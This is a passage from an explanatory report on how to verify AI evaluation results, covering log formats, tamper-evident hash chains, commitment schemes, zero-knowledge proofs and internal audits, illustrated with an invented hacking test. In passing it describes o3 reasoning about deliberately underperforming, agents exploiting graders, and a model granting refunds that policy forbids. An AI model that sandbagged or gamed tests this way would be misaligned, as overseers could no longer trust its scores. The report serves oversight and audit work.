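      "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous"
    },
    "score": 0.278
  }],
  "additional_details":
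    "20 crashed runs excluded; 10 exploits counted as failures"
}
```

The label "first_party" means the model's developer ran the test. The record gives no token limit, and the format treats the omission as missing information, so nobody will mistake it for a default value. The counting rule, which is important here, goes into a free-text field for information that has no field of its own.

The format is useful when published scores conflict. The model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU in one harness and 48.8 in another. Batzner and colleagues keep both results as valid records and name the harness in each. They also give the example of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total error on the text and N is the text's length, which some programs count in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same total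 error gives 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, so readers of a paper that reports only "perplexity" have to guess which unit it used.

Records of individual runs can also show why two results differ. Batzner and colleagues repeated fourteen public benchmarks on three models and compared the answers one by one with the official ones. On one benchmark, the official records for the model Pythia contained empty answers, all scored zero, while the repeat produced real answers with low scores. On another, the two sets of records contained different questions, although both had used the same recipe. An average score would have hidden both problems. But the researchers couldn't always identify the cause, because the official records lacked details of how the model had been served.

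The format has few required fields, so it can take in old and incomplete results. By May 2026 the collection held more than 200,000 results on 22,235 models. The drawback is that most records contain little detail. On average, only 23% of records include the model's temperature setting when each of the 31 source formats has equal weight. The repository's rules forbid overwriting a record once the project accepts it, and corrections go in as separate entries. The repository still depends on what contributors choose to send.

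### Following a score through five levels

*Evaluation Cards* builds on this collection. Reuel and colleagues replace the usual entry of model, benchmark and score with a path through five levels. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Level | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks with a common subject or origin | MATH |
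| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | advanced-math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | accuracy |

A reader who follows the path learns that "0.994 on MATH" is the accuracy on one part of one version of the test. Warnings about missing information attach to the whole path, not to the benchmark's name. The path identifies a score precisely but doesn't explain how it was produced. In the invented test, 27.8% and 56% would have different paths, because one is a share of runs and the other a share of tasks. But 27.8% and 33.3% would share a path, because both are success rates per run on the same tasks and the rule for crashes and exploits isn't one of the five levels.

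Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 public results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path, 96.5% lacked at least one setting from a minimal list for repeating the test. For ordinary benchmarks the list has only two items, temperature and maximum output length, so even the remaining 3.5% may be hard to repeat. The 96.5% figure is higher than the 78% on the project's website, but the two counts may not cover the same fields or the same snapshot of the data. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while developers' entries contained none.

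Benchmark documentation had a median completeness of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28. This figure probably exaggerates the problem. Many of the 28 fields come from automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The project had therefore probably not yet described the median benchmark, regardless of what its creators had published. Similarly, an empty temperature field may mean that a developer never reported the value, or that the value was in a PDF and was not added to the collection.

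Only one party, usually an outsider rather than the model's developer, had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Results that came only from developers made up 15.1% on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks, so the problem is the lack of a second measurement rather than self-reporting. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, the results in 94 of 181 groups differed by more than the project's 5% threshold, though this threshold does not allow for chance variation.

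All of these results come from public benchmarks. The collection mostly excludes the internal tests behind a safety report, such as Anthropic's private questions on biological weapons, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for them. A developer may well store the temperature of every internal run without publishing it. If so, the data only has to be exported, which software could do with almost no effort. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* describes a sensible way to treat the gaps in the meantime. The project never estimates a missing value, and it shows empty fields alongside the filled ones, treating each as a claim that nobody has made.

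### Why a score needs its log

Kirgis and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can interpret an agent's score without studying the logs. People use a score to infer that a model has a certain ability, that the ability will be useful outside the test, and that the model is safe to deploy, but a pass or fail is weak evidence for any of these. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it. OpenAI's o3, for example, has reasoned about deliberately underperforming on a test of its abilities before giving an honest answer.

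The main evidence comes from τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and must follow the company's policy. The researchers had logs from 13 models and started with tasks that almost every model failed, especially those where stronger models did relatively worse. Language models then read the full logs and judged whether the grader had been right, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had faults in the database or the grading.

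Without those tasks, the average share that a model solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40%. Both 20.8% of 50 tasks and 40% of 25 are about ten, so the typical model reliably solved about ten of the sound tasks and almost none of the faulty ones. The score nearly doubled because the number of tasks halved. The search began with tasks that models failed, and removing failures always raises a score, so the rise alone doesn't show that the tasks were faulty. The check by hand partly answers this objection, and another team had independently found many of the same faults. In a test of a dangerous ability, an error of this kind would make a model look half as capable as it is.

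The logs also showed a difference between two models with roughly equal benchmark scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent for refunds or upgrades that the policy didn't allow, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that evaluators should write better tests, but think that no one can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. A more serious objection to relying on logs is the amount of reading they require. A log can run to a million tokens, so evaluators use language models to read it, and those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues respond that spotting one kind of behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. That seems right for something like an improper refund, but it is less obvious for a transcript about virology,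 where a human would need years of training to check the model's judgement. Their argument is also specific to agents. The logs of a multiple-choice test with no tools contain much less to find, although the answer format and the settings still matter.

### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

All of this assumes that the log still contains what the harness wrote. Inspect's documentation lists functions for both reading and writing logs. UK AISI has to provide the writing function so that users can rescore or repair their results, but this means anyone with access to the file can change it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports the same weakness in commercial tools. Its survey of the documentation of eleven products that record what agents do found none that could prove its stored records unaltered. The paper promotes a rival system, but the claim is easy to check.

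The standard remedy is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest, typically 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing one character gives a completely different one. For the functions in common use, nobody knows a practical way to make another file that matches a given file's digest. To protect a log, the software includes each entry's digest in the input used to compute the next entry's digest.

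| Entry | Input to the hash function | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run 1: success | entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2. Run 2: crashed | 7c1e and entry 2 | 91d0 |
| 3. Run 3: failure | 91d0 and entry 3 | 4fa8 |

If H is the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the entries, the digests are h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) and h₃ = H(h₂, e₃). When the test ends, the harness sends the last digest, 4fa8, to someone outside the company.

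Suppose a month later an employee changes entry 2 from "crashed" to "failure". A checker recomputes the digests. Entry 1 still gives 7c1e, but entry 2 now gives, say, c35b. Since c35b is part of the input for entry 3, the final digest also changes, perhaps to 0e72. It doesn't match the 4fa8 that was sent outside the organization, so the checker knows someone has altered the log. Deleting or moving entry 2 would have the same effect.

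Without the outside copy, the employee could recompute every later digest in a fraction of a second and produce a consistent log. They could also delete entry 3 undetected, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain that ends in 91d0.

The harness adds a digital signature by signing the final digest with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that digest. A signed timestamp from an independent service shows that the log existed by a certain date. Larger systems arrange the digests in a tree instead of a line, so someone can prove that one run belongs to a log of a million runs by revealing about 20 digests, without showing the other runs. This could be useful for safety tests, where a developer may want to release one harmless transcript and keep the rest secret.

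These techniques are decades old, and NovaFabric combines them for agents. In tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering that its author tried. It also recorded every expected model call and every expected call through the tool protocol it monitors, but only about 65% of everything it should have captured across ten scenarios. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, but the record may have been incomplete at that point. The software is experimental, and no independent party has yet tried to verify its output.

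Signatures can also connect a result to the model that was tested. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, suggest that developers sign statements about a model's training, security scans and basic tests, and include the digest of the model file in each statement. A company that downloads the file can compute its digest and check that it matches the one in the statements. This would prevent a developer from quoting a good result for one checkpoint and releasing another, if outsiders can get the file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper without experimental results, and it warns that an intact file can still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare input triggers.

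### False entries and missing runs

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the grader marks an exploit as a success, or an engineer types a false result before the software computes the first hash, every later check will confirm that the false entry is unchanged. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes this about NovaFabric, where whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. A partial defence is to have the harness sign each entry as it happens, on a machine that the evaluation team can't control. Entering a false result would then require tampering with the harness, not just editing text.

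A run that never enters the log is harder to deal with. A developer could carry out the whole evaluation five times, keep an intact chain for each, and show only the one with the most convenient result. Every digest in that log would still match. Suppose a model's true success rate on the invented test is exactly 30%, the threshold for stronger safeguards. An evaluation of 200 independent runs has about a 47% chance of measuring a rate below 30%. If the developer completes five such evaluations, there is about a 96% chance that at least one will measure a rate below the threshold.

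Committing to the list of runs in advance makes this more difficult. Lecture slides from Aalto University (2026) describe a commitment scheme as a way to lock in data and settings now and open them later. For the hacking test, it could work as follows:

1. Before the first run, the developer writes a list of all 200 runs, with the task, the attempt number, the digest of the checkpoint and the rule for crashes and exploits.
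2. It adds a long random number to the list, computes the digest of both together and sends it to an outside register. Without the random number, an outsider could guess likely lists, hash them and look for a match.
3. The harness carries out the runs and chains the log entries as before.
4. Afterwards the developer opens the commitment by giving an auditor the list and the random number. The auditor recomputes the digest and checks that every run on the list has an entry in the log.

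If the developer hands over a log of 180 runs, the auditor will see that 20 are missing. The developer also can't switch to a more flattering counting rule after seeing the results, because the rule was on the list. An outsider who sees only the published report benefits less, unless the developer makes the list public.

The gap doesn't close completely, because a developer can still rehearse in private and commit only once it likes the results, or register five lists and open only one. A numbered public register would reveal the other four commitments, but not the rehearsals. Finding those would require records that the evaluation team doesn't keep, such as the computing cluster's own log of which jobs ran. Very few published results have even a plan registered in advance. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to such a plan, and Reuel and colleagues found it filled in for 0.0% of the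 benchmarks in their collection.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A signed log shows that a developer vouches for a score, but not that the score came from the model in question. The obvious way to check is to run the model again, but that requires access to its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves), which the developer wants to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle solve this, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

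The developer would first publish a commitment C to the weights, made from the weights w and a random number r. After the test it would publish a score s and a proof that some w and r exist such that Commit(w, r) = C and Score(w, T) = s, where T is the set of tasks. A checker needs only C, T, s and the proof. If the tasks are also secret, the developer can commit to them in the same way, but the checker then has to take someone else's word that they are good. The proof would have to cover every calculation the model makes in every run, including the random choices between possible words. It would not cover the outside world, so if the agent uses a web browser, the proof could show what the model did with a page but not that the page was genuine.

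The main obstacle is the computing needed to make the proofs. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing systems offer strong guarantees, but that making the proofs takes prohibitively more computing than running the model. They propose a lighter kind of proof. To take an invented figure, if proving a calculation took 1,000 times as much work as doing it, proving a one-day evaluation would occupy the same cluster for nearly three years. Agent tests would be particularly demanding, since each run may involve hundreds of thousands of tokens and the developer would have to repeat the proof for every checkpoint.

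Specialists disagree about the prospects for zero-knowledge proofs. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, designs a system for checking an agreement between rival states and treats the proofs as an option if they become viable. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but they are writing about proving how much computing a company used to train a model. Success in proving that a developer stayed under a limit on training wouldn't guarantee success in proving a score on 200 hacking runs.

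Trusted hardware replaces the computationally demanding proof with a statement signed by a processor. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the processor, which loads the model, the harness and the tasks into a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read, and computes their digests. When the evaluation ends, the processor signs a statement containing those digests and the score. A checker verifies the manufacturer's signature and compares the digests with the published ones. The developer never reveals the weights, and the model runs normally. Seyedkazemi Ardebili cites a system called *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that already does something similar for individual actions, using protected virtual machines and graphics processors. But the checker has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of a machine that is probably in the developer's building.

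Both methods depend on the details of the set-up. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines protocols that let auditors measure a model's accuracy or fairness without seeing inside it, and finds gaps between what the protocols assume and how audits work. Safety tests could have similar gaps. A proof about committed weights would give little assurance if customers later received a different model, or if the developer had trained the model on the test questions before committing to it.

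### Whether a verified process is worth trusting

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) raises a broader objection. It argues that technical verification depends on turning messy governance questions into something a computer can check, and that the field has made systematic mistakes in doing so. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and people end up trusting a process that doesn't deserve it. For safety reports, the worry is that people will treat an authentic log as proof of a good test, and hold companies accountable for the record instead of the model.

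The Meta case from the previous section shows how that could happen. Meta could have committed to its hacking tests in advance, chained the log, signed it and produced a zero-knowledge proof of the 5% result that other researchers later raised to 100%. Every check would have passed, and the evidence would still have been worthless. It might have been harder to challenge, because a critic would have had to explain to the public why a mathematically proven number was misleading.

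Supporters of verification can reasonably reply with a more modest claim than the one Paris and colleagues attack. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report, argues that outsiders can't hold a developer to vague principles, and it describes precise claims backed by evidence as one crucial step towards accountability. Criticism of a test's substance also needs reliable records. Having the logs allowed Kirgis and colleagues to show that half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline were faulty. If developers could quietly rewrite their logs, they could respond to such a finding by changing the evidence.

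The objection applies most strongly to the verification methods that hide the most. A zero-knowledge proof of a score conceals the transcripts, which a critic would need to notice a missing tool, a broken grader or a model that was deliberately underperforming. It certifies the kind of bare result that proponents of log analysis warn against. A tamper-evident log is much less vulnerable to this objection if someone outside the evaluation team is allowed to read it and knows enough to judge its contents.

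## The case for auditing the process from the inside

A log contains only what the harness and the evaluators put into it, and it can be accurate even when the work behind it went wrong. Suppose the team in the invented hacking test first drops the crashed runs, gets 33.3%, and sees that the model has passed the policy's 30% threshold. Someone then reads the transcripts of the 60 successes, finds the ten exploits, and lowers the figure to 27.8%. Nobody reads the 120 failures. If the grader wrongly rejected four honest solutions among them, the correct figure is 54 out of 180, or exactly 30%, and the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Every log entry is authentic, and the report can describe the exploits in full. But an auditor could find the problem in an afternoon by asking the researchers when they began reading transcripts and why they read only the successes.

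Some errors aren't the fault of any one person. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) borrows a point from safety engineering, that several decisions can each be right from the decision-maker's point of view and still cause trouble together. Suppose an engineer lowers the token budget because practice runs never came near it, and a week later a colleague gives the model a tool that returns very long outputs. Both changes are sensible and appear in the configuration files, but together they cut many runs short, and the grader marks those runs as failures. The log contains all the facts, but an auditor would probably notice the connection only after talking to both people.

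Accountants already distinguish between checking records and checking how people make them. In business accounting, according to Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, an audit compares a company's statements and records with the activities they describe. An assurance engagement also examines the processes that produce the records, for example by asking employees for feedback and watching how people work. (Raji and colleagues call both of these auditing, as do most writers on AI.)

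Internal auditors make a related distinction between design and operation. A control is anything that should prevent or catch an error, such as a second person's approval. Its design is adequate if it would work when people follow it, and it operates effectively if people follow it and it works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, which would have reassured anyone who read only the policies, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them.

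An evaluation can also differ from its protocol. METR reviewed the method OpenAI had used to test whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous levels of capability. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR worked from documentation alone. Such a review can find flaws in the method but can't establish that the testers followed it.

### Where the methods come from

Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed an audit for a company's own employees to carry out before a product launches. They called it SMACTR, after its five stages: Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection. The auditors first settle what the system is for and which principles it should meet. In the mapping stage, they use interviews and existing documents to find out who is involved and how the product gets built, but don't test anything. They then collect the documents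 that should exist, run their own tests, and compare the results with the company's principles before agreeing on fixes with the engineers.

SMACTR addresses ethical harm, especially unfair treatment of particular groups. The paper illustrates the framework with two fictional projects, a tool to screen for child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, so it offers no evidence of how well the framework performs at a real company. Still, the mapping stage applies to evaluation data with little change. The design history file, an idea from medicine, also applies. US law requires makers of medical devices to document each stage of design and keep the evidence in this file. Raji and colleagues propose the same for algorithms, so that someone can later reconstruct the key decisions.

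They also expect auditors to find documents scattered across teams or missing altogether. If documents are missing, the auditor can write them afterwards or make the team do it. That is reasonable for a product description but risky for provenance. A list of crashed runs written from memory a month later looks just like one written on the day of the test, so the later list should carry its real date and author.

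Process maps have a precedent in official statistics. Government departments collect data for their own work, such as paying benefits, and statisticians later turn it into published figures. The UK Statistics Authority's *Administrative Data Quality Assurance Toolkit* (2015) covers four areas of practice, each with four levels: how the data is collected, how statisticians communicate with the suppliers, what checks the suppliers make, and what checks the statisticians make.

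| Level | What the statisticians provide on data collection |
|---|---|
| A0: none | No investigation or documentation; this breaches the official code of practice |
| A1: basic | An outline of the collection process and its main stages |
| A2: enhanced | A fuller description, for example a process map, with likely sources of bias and error |
| A3: comprehensive | Who collects the data, how and why; problems with individual data items; the results of independent audits |

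The UK Statistics Authority's *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data (QAAD)* (2015) explains that the right level of assurance depends on how likely problems are and on the public interest in the figures. The statisticians choose a level first, but the regulator can decide that it is too low. Its assessors ask for evidence of what the statisticians did and why, and that they keep their arrangements under review. The standard doesn't apply to AI developers. If it did, a number used to decide whether a dangerous model needs more safeguards would presumably belong at A3.

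*Frontier AI Auditing* applies this kind of scrutiny to AI companies. It recommends that outside auditors follow a standard process that is traceable and, where feasible, automated and reproducible, and that they set their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. The company may correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The paper also warns against judging a whole organisation from a test of one component, a mistake an auditor could easily make by checking only the grader in the hacking test.

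### Drawing the map

A process map for an evaluation result takes four steps.

1. Pick one published claim and copy its exact words, with the date of the document. "The model succeeded in 27.8% of runs, below our threshold of 30%" is specific enough. "The model does not pose a serious hacking risk" isn't, because it rests on several results and a judgement, and each of those needs its own map.
2. List the actors, meaning every person, team and program that touched the data or made a choice about it. An organisation chart is a poor guide to this, so the auditor should ask each person whom they got the data from and whom they gave it to. Kim and colleagues use a matrix that shows how far each stakeholder is involved at each stage, and a separate set of interview questions for each.
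3. Draw every handover, transformation and decision in order. In a handover, data passes from one actor to another and should stay the same. A transformation changes it on purpose, as when a grader turns a transcript into a verdict. A decision is a choice between options that could give different results.
4. Mark three things at every step: the record that should exist, the control, and the likely failure.

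Raji and colleagues recommend failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing how each part of a design could fail. Many internal auditors simply ask the team what could go wrong at each step. Either way, the people who do the work supply most of the answers, since they know which tool tends to break and who has the password to the results folder.

The map below applies general audit practice to the invented hacking test and doesn't describe any real developer.

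| Step | Type | Actor | Expected record | Control | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the test | Decision | Evaluation lead | Dated plan with 50 tasks, four attempts each, counting rule and threshold | Someone outside the team holds a copy | The team changes the rule after seeing results |
| 2. Supply the model | Handover | Training team | Digest of the checkpoint; safeguards on or off | Harness rejects any other file | Wrong checkpoint |
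| 3. Run the tasks | Transformation | Harness and cluster | 200 job records and 200 log entries | Daily comparison of the two counts | Runs outside the official log |
| 4. Set crashes aside | Decision | Infrastructure engineer | List of 20 runs, each with a reason | Second person approves each exclusion | A crash that the model caused counts as a machine fault |
| 5. Grade | Transformation | Grading program | 60 successes, 120 failures, grader's version | People regrade a random sample | Grader rejects honest solutions |
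| 6. Look for exploits | Decision | Two researchers | List of all transcripts read; ten exploits | Researchers read failures as well as successes, without knowing the score | Reading stops once the figure is convenient |
| 7. Calculate | Transformation | Analyst's script | Script version, input file, 50/180 | Second analyst recalculates | Script reads an old file |
| 8. Compare with threshold | Decision | Safety committee | Minutes with the figure, threshold and names | Committee sees the result under every counting rule | Minutes contain only the conclusion |
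| 9. Write and publish | Transformation | Authors and reviewers | Link from the sentence to the script's output; comments; drafts | Someone who didn't write the text checks every number | "27.8% of runs" becomes "27.8% of tasks" |

The crashed runs drop out of the process at step 4 and never return, while the ten exploits re-enter it as failures at step 6. An auditor should diagram every point where data leaves the process and record where it went. Runs that never return don't affect any later step, so nobody working on those steps will notice if too many disappear.

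An empty cell is also a finding. If nobody can produce a list of the transcripts that the researchers read, the auditor knows before running any tests that part of the record behind the 27.8% is missing. Gaps at decisions usually matter more than gaps at handovers, because an auditor can detect a file that changed in transit by comparing two digests but has nothing to compare when a choice wasn't recorded.

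The auditor's map of the process should describe what people actually do, including any spreadsheet they email around because the official database is slow. The written procedure is useful mainly for comparison. Where the two differ, the auditor should find out why before calling it a violation, because the departure is sometimes better justified than the procedure.

### Tests that use the map

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one result through the pipeline with the people who handled it. They might choose the second attempt at task 17, which the grader passed and the researchers later marked as an exploit. The auditor opens the job record, finds the log entry, reads the transcript, watches a researcher apply the rule for exploits, finds the run in the analyst's input file and confirms that it counts as a failure in the 50 out of 180. Each person should perform their step instead of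 describing it. An awkward result is a better choice than an ordinary success because it passes through more decisions. A walkthrough tests whether the map is right, but one run can't show how common errors are.

To vouch for the published 27.8%, the auditor asks for the 50 runs in the numerator and the 180 in the denominator, and checks that each exists, used the right checkpoint and has a transcript that supports the verdict. If the analyst's script counted a run twice, or someone typed in a success that never happened, the count will include an entry with no run of its own to support it. To trace, the auditor picks jobs from the cluster's records and follows each one until it reaches the published figure or is excluded at a documented step.

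The two tests find different errors because they sample from different sets. Vouching samples from the runs behind the published figure, so it can find runs that never took place. It can't find omitted runs, however large the sample, because they aren't in that set. Tracing samples from the runs that took place and can find any that were left out of the figure, but it can't find invented ones. A company that omitted runs could therefore make its reports look sound by inviting an auditor to vouch for every number in them, and an honest auditor would find nothing wrong.

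An auditor who starts tracing from a sample of the evaluation team's own log will still miss any rehearsal the team never logged. The cluster's job records are a better source, since the people who run the cluster keep them for their own reasons, such as allocating computing time.

Reconciliation compares totals instead of individual records. It needs little reading, so it makes sense to do it first. For example, the auditor could ask the cluster's operators how many jobs used this checkpoint with the hacking tasks.

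| Invented counts | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Cluster's records | 260 |
| Tagged as debugging | 40 |
| In the plan and the log | 200 |
| Unexplained | 20 |

The log is internally consistent. Its 60 successes, 120 failures and 20 crashes add up to 200 runs, and excluding the crashes gives the published denominator of 180. The discrepancy appears only when the auditor checks the log against an outside source. The auditor looks up the 20 crashed jobs and learns that an engineer repeated them over a weekend, that 14 of the repeats succeeded honestly, and that the team left them out because the plan said to exclude crashes. With the repeats, the model would have 64 successes in 200 runs, or 32%, which is above the threshold. The team followed its own rule and nobody lied, but the safety committee would surely have wanted to know about the repeats. The 40 debugging jobs are also worth checking, because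 the team chose those tags.

Tests of controls check whether the safeguards in the map work. The UK Statistics Authority's first tip for statisticians is "Don't trust the safeguards", under which the Authority advises checking that they function.

 

The auditor first considers the design of the regrading control at step 5. If people regrade only successes, they will never find an honest solution that the grader rejected. The auditor then looks at the control's operation: who regraded which runs and when, how often they disagreed with the program, and what happened after a disagreement. The auditor can test the control directly by slipping ten transcripts with known exploits into the researchers' pile and counting how many they find. The UK Statistics Authority also tells statisticians to corroborate their figures, which here could mean rerunning a few tasks on a separate machine.

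Gomez and colleagues list the evidence that an internal auditor at an AI developer would need and give an example test for each item. Several of the tests are directly relevant to published safety claims.

| Evidence | Example test |
|---|---|
| Weights of unreleased models | Verify cryptographically that the version in the safety evaluation is the one in production |
| Change logs for code and settings | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes |
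| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Confirm that the testers made a rigorous effort to bring out the model's abilities |
| Minutes of the board and risk committee | Find out whether any release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |
| The company's safety framework | Find documented cases in which it stopped or changed a decision |

The last test is hard to interpret because an absence of such cases could mean either that the framework has no effect or that the company's models have never come near a threshold. The list's entry for provenance records covers only training data. An auditor of evaluation results would have to write equivalent tests, and could reasonably start from the process map.

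### How many records to check

Reading transcripts takes time, so auditors usually check a sample. Suppose an auditor draws 59 records at random and finds no errors. If a share p of all records is wrong, the chance that n random records are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With 58 records it is 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that brings the chance below 5%. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%, meaning that a set of records with an error rate of 5% or more would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the error rate is that low.

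To lower the limit on the error rate from 5% to 1%, the auditor would need to check 299 records and find no errors. A single error among the 59 records would raise the limit to about 7.8%.

The calculation assumes that every record had the same chance of selection. Random selection means the errors don't have to be scattered evenly, but the auditor can't save effort by selecting whole tasks instead of individual records. Fifteen tasks with four attempts each make 60 records, but if a faulty answer key spoils all four attempts at a task, the auditor has in effect checked only 15 items. Finding no errors in 15 tasks shows only that the error rate is below about 18%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. An auditor who misses half of them can claim only that the rate is below about 10%. The result applies only to the set that was sampled, so 59 clean records from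 the log provide no evidence about runs that were never logged.

The formula assumes a very large set of records. For only 200 runs, 51 clean records would rule out ten or more errors. That isn't enough for the hacking test, where four wrongly rejected solutions would raise the result to the threshold. To be 95% confident that fewer than four of the 200 records are wrong, the auditor would need 105 clean ones. An auditor concerned only with rejected solutions can sample from the 120 failures and would need 63 clean ones. The tolerable error rate should therefore depend on the distance between the result and the threshold. A score of 5% against a threshold of 30% needs far less checking than a score of 27.8%.

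### An audit department inside the developer

All of these tests need someone who can question staff, see the cluster's records and return with follow-up questions. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers set up an internal audit department, as is standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. It would report directly to the board, so that the managers whose work it examines couldn't suppress its findings. The department could examine the models, the systems around them such as logging and access controls, or the governance that authorises a release. An evaluation result passes through all three between the checkpoint in step 2 of the map above and the safety committee in step 8.

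In their sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allot 100 days to an audit of hacking evaluations and list interviews with the evaluators among the evidence. Auditors can give "reasonable assurance" only when they have enough suitable evidence to support the conclusion. When they have done less work or had less access, they give the weaker "limited assurance". An auditor who could read the evaluation protocol but not talk to the team should offer only limited assurance. Gomez and colleagues also suggest rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, because annual audits may lag behind the models. They cite an estimate of one major release about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of model evaluations would coincide with roughly one release in three.

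The obvious weakness is that the auditors work for the company. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Gomez and colleagues recommend that staff who move into audit from technical or safety teams wait before they examine controls they helped design. They think the most promising arrangement is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts more weight on independence and recommends third-party verification.

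Employees probably have the advantage in finding honest mistakes. They know the systems and can watch an evaluation as it happens, and nobody has much reason to hide a scoring bug from them. The weekend repeats are a harder case because, although an employee could find them, the finding would go to the board, and readers of the published safety report would learn of it only if the company chose to tell them. The public has little reason to accept a company's word that its own staff found no withheld results, so an outsider who has seen the records needs to confirm it.

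There is little direct evidence that process audits improve AI systems. Kim and colleagues tried their framework on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts. They report early signs that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system. They didn't try to show that a better process leads to better outcomes, which they say would take long studies across many fields. Gomez and colleagues present a design but no trial of it. The case for process audits at AI developers therefore rests mainly on experience in other industries, and on errors that are difficult to find any other way, such as the unread failures in the hacking test.

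### Errors in the audit itself

An audit has its own pipeline of scripts, samples and judgement calls. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded what went wrong in theirs. They were checking whether safety benchmarks measure what they should, by editing the test questions and seeing how the score changed. Rewording a question should not change the score, but an edit that reverses the right answer should. They applied this method to five benchmarks and two small open models, with 200 questions per benchmark, and ran into five kinds of error.

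| Kind of error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Edits that never reached the model | A change to the answer labels had no effect on any question in two benchmarks, because the scoring program built its own prompts |
| Faulty extraction of answers | A text-matching program could read only 44% of one model's answers, and the pipeline marked the rest as wrong |
| Scoring against the benchmark's rules | A model scored 0.99 on a test of stereotyping, apparently excellent, because the software treated the stereotyped sentence as correct |
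| Broken pairing | The program that calculated uncertainty resampled original and edited questions separately, although they belonged in pairs |
| Misread metric | On a test where a fair model shouldn't react to an edit, the metric treated the lack of reaction as a bad sign |

All five could produce normal-looking numbers. The first is especially awkward for auditors because Li and colleagues did check for it. They compared the edited prompts with the originals and found that only 0.2% of the edits on one benchmark and 1.8% on the other had no effect. But the prompts they checked came from an older part of the software. In the prompts the scoring program used, none of the edits had any effect.

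Li and colleagues also introduced a new bug while fixing an old one. A new scoring method for ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, checked only the model's 50 most likely next words or word fragments. The two possible answers were usually not among them, so the program defaulted to the more common answer, and two families of edits appeared to have exactly zero effect. They noticed only because they inspected the underlying probabilities for each model and benchmark after the rerun.

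They now propose six checks that a result should pass before anyone uses it as confirmed evidence. Among other things, the edits must reach the scoring program, the unedited score must beat guessing, and every repair must come with a test that fails on the old code. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark qualified as confirmed, but none could have, because they had not yet implemented two of the six checks. The result is therefore not evidence about the quality of the benchmarks. The study is also a single case, and its list contains only errors they happened to encounter, so it can't show how common such errors are or whether audits based on interviews and run counts suffer from the same ones.

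Suppose the auditor of the hacking test writes a script that searches the cluster's records for the checkpoint's name, but the engineer who repeated the crashed runs had renamed the file. The script finds no unexplained jobs, so the reconciliation looks perfect. The auditor can ask the cluster's operators to plant a few jobs under odd names and see whether the script finds them. Searching by the file's digest would be better still, since renaming the file doesn't change its digest.

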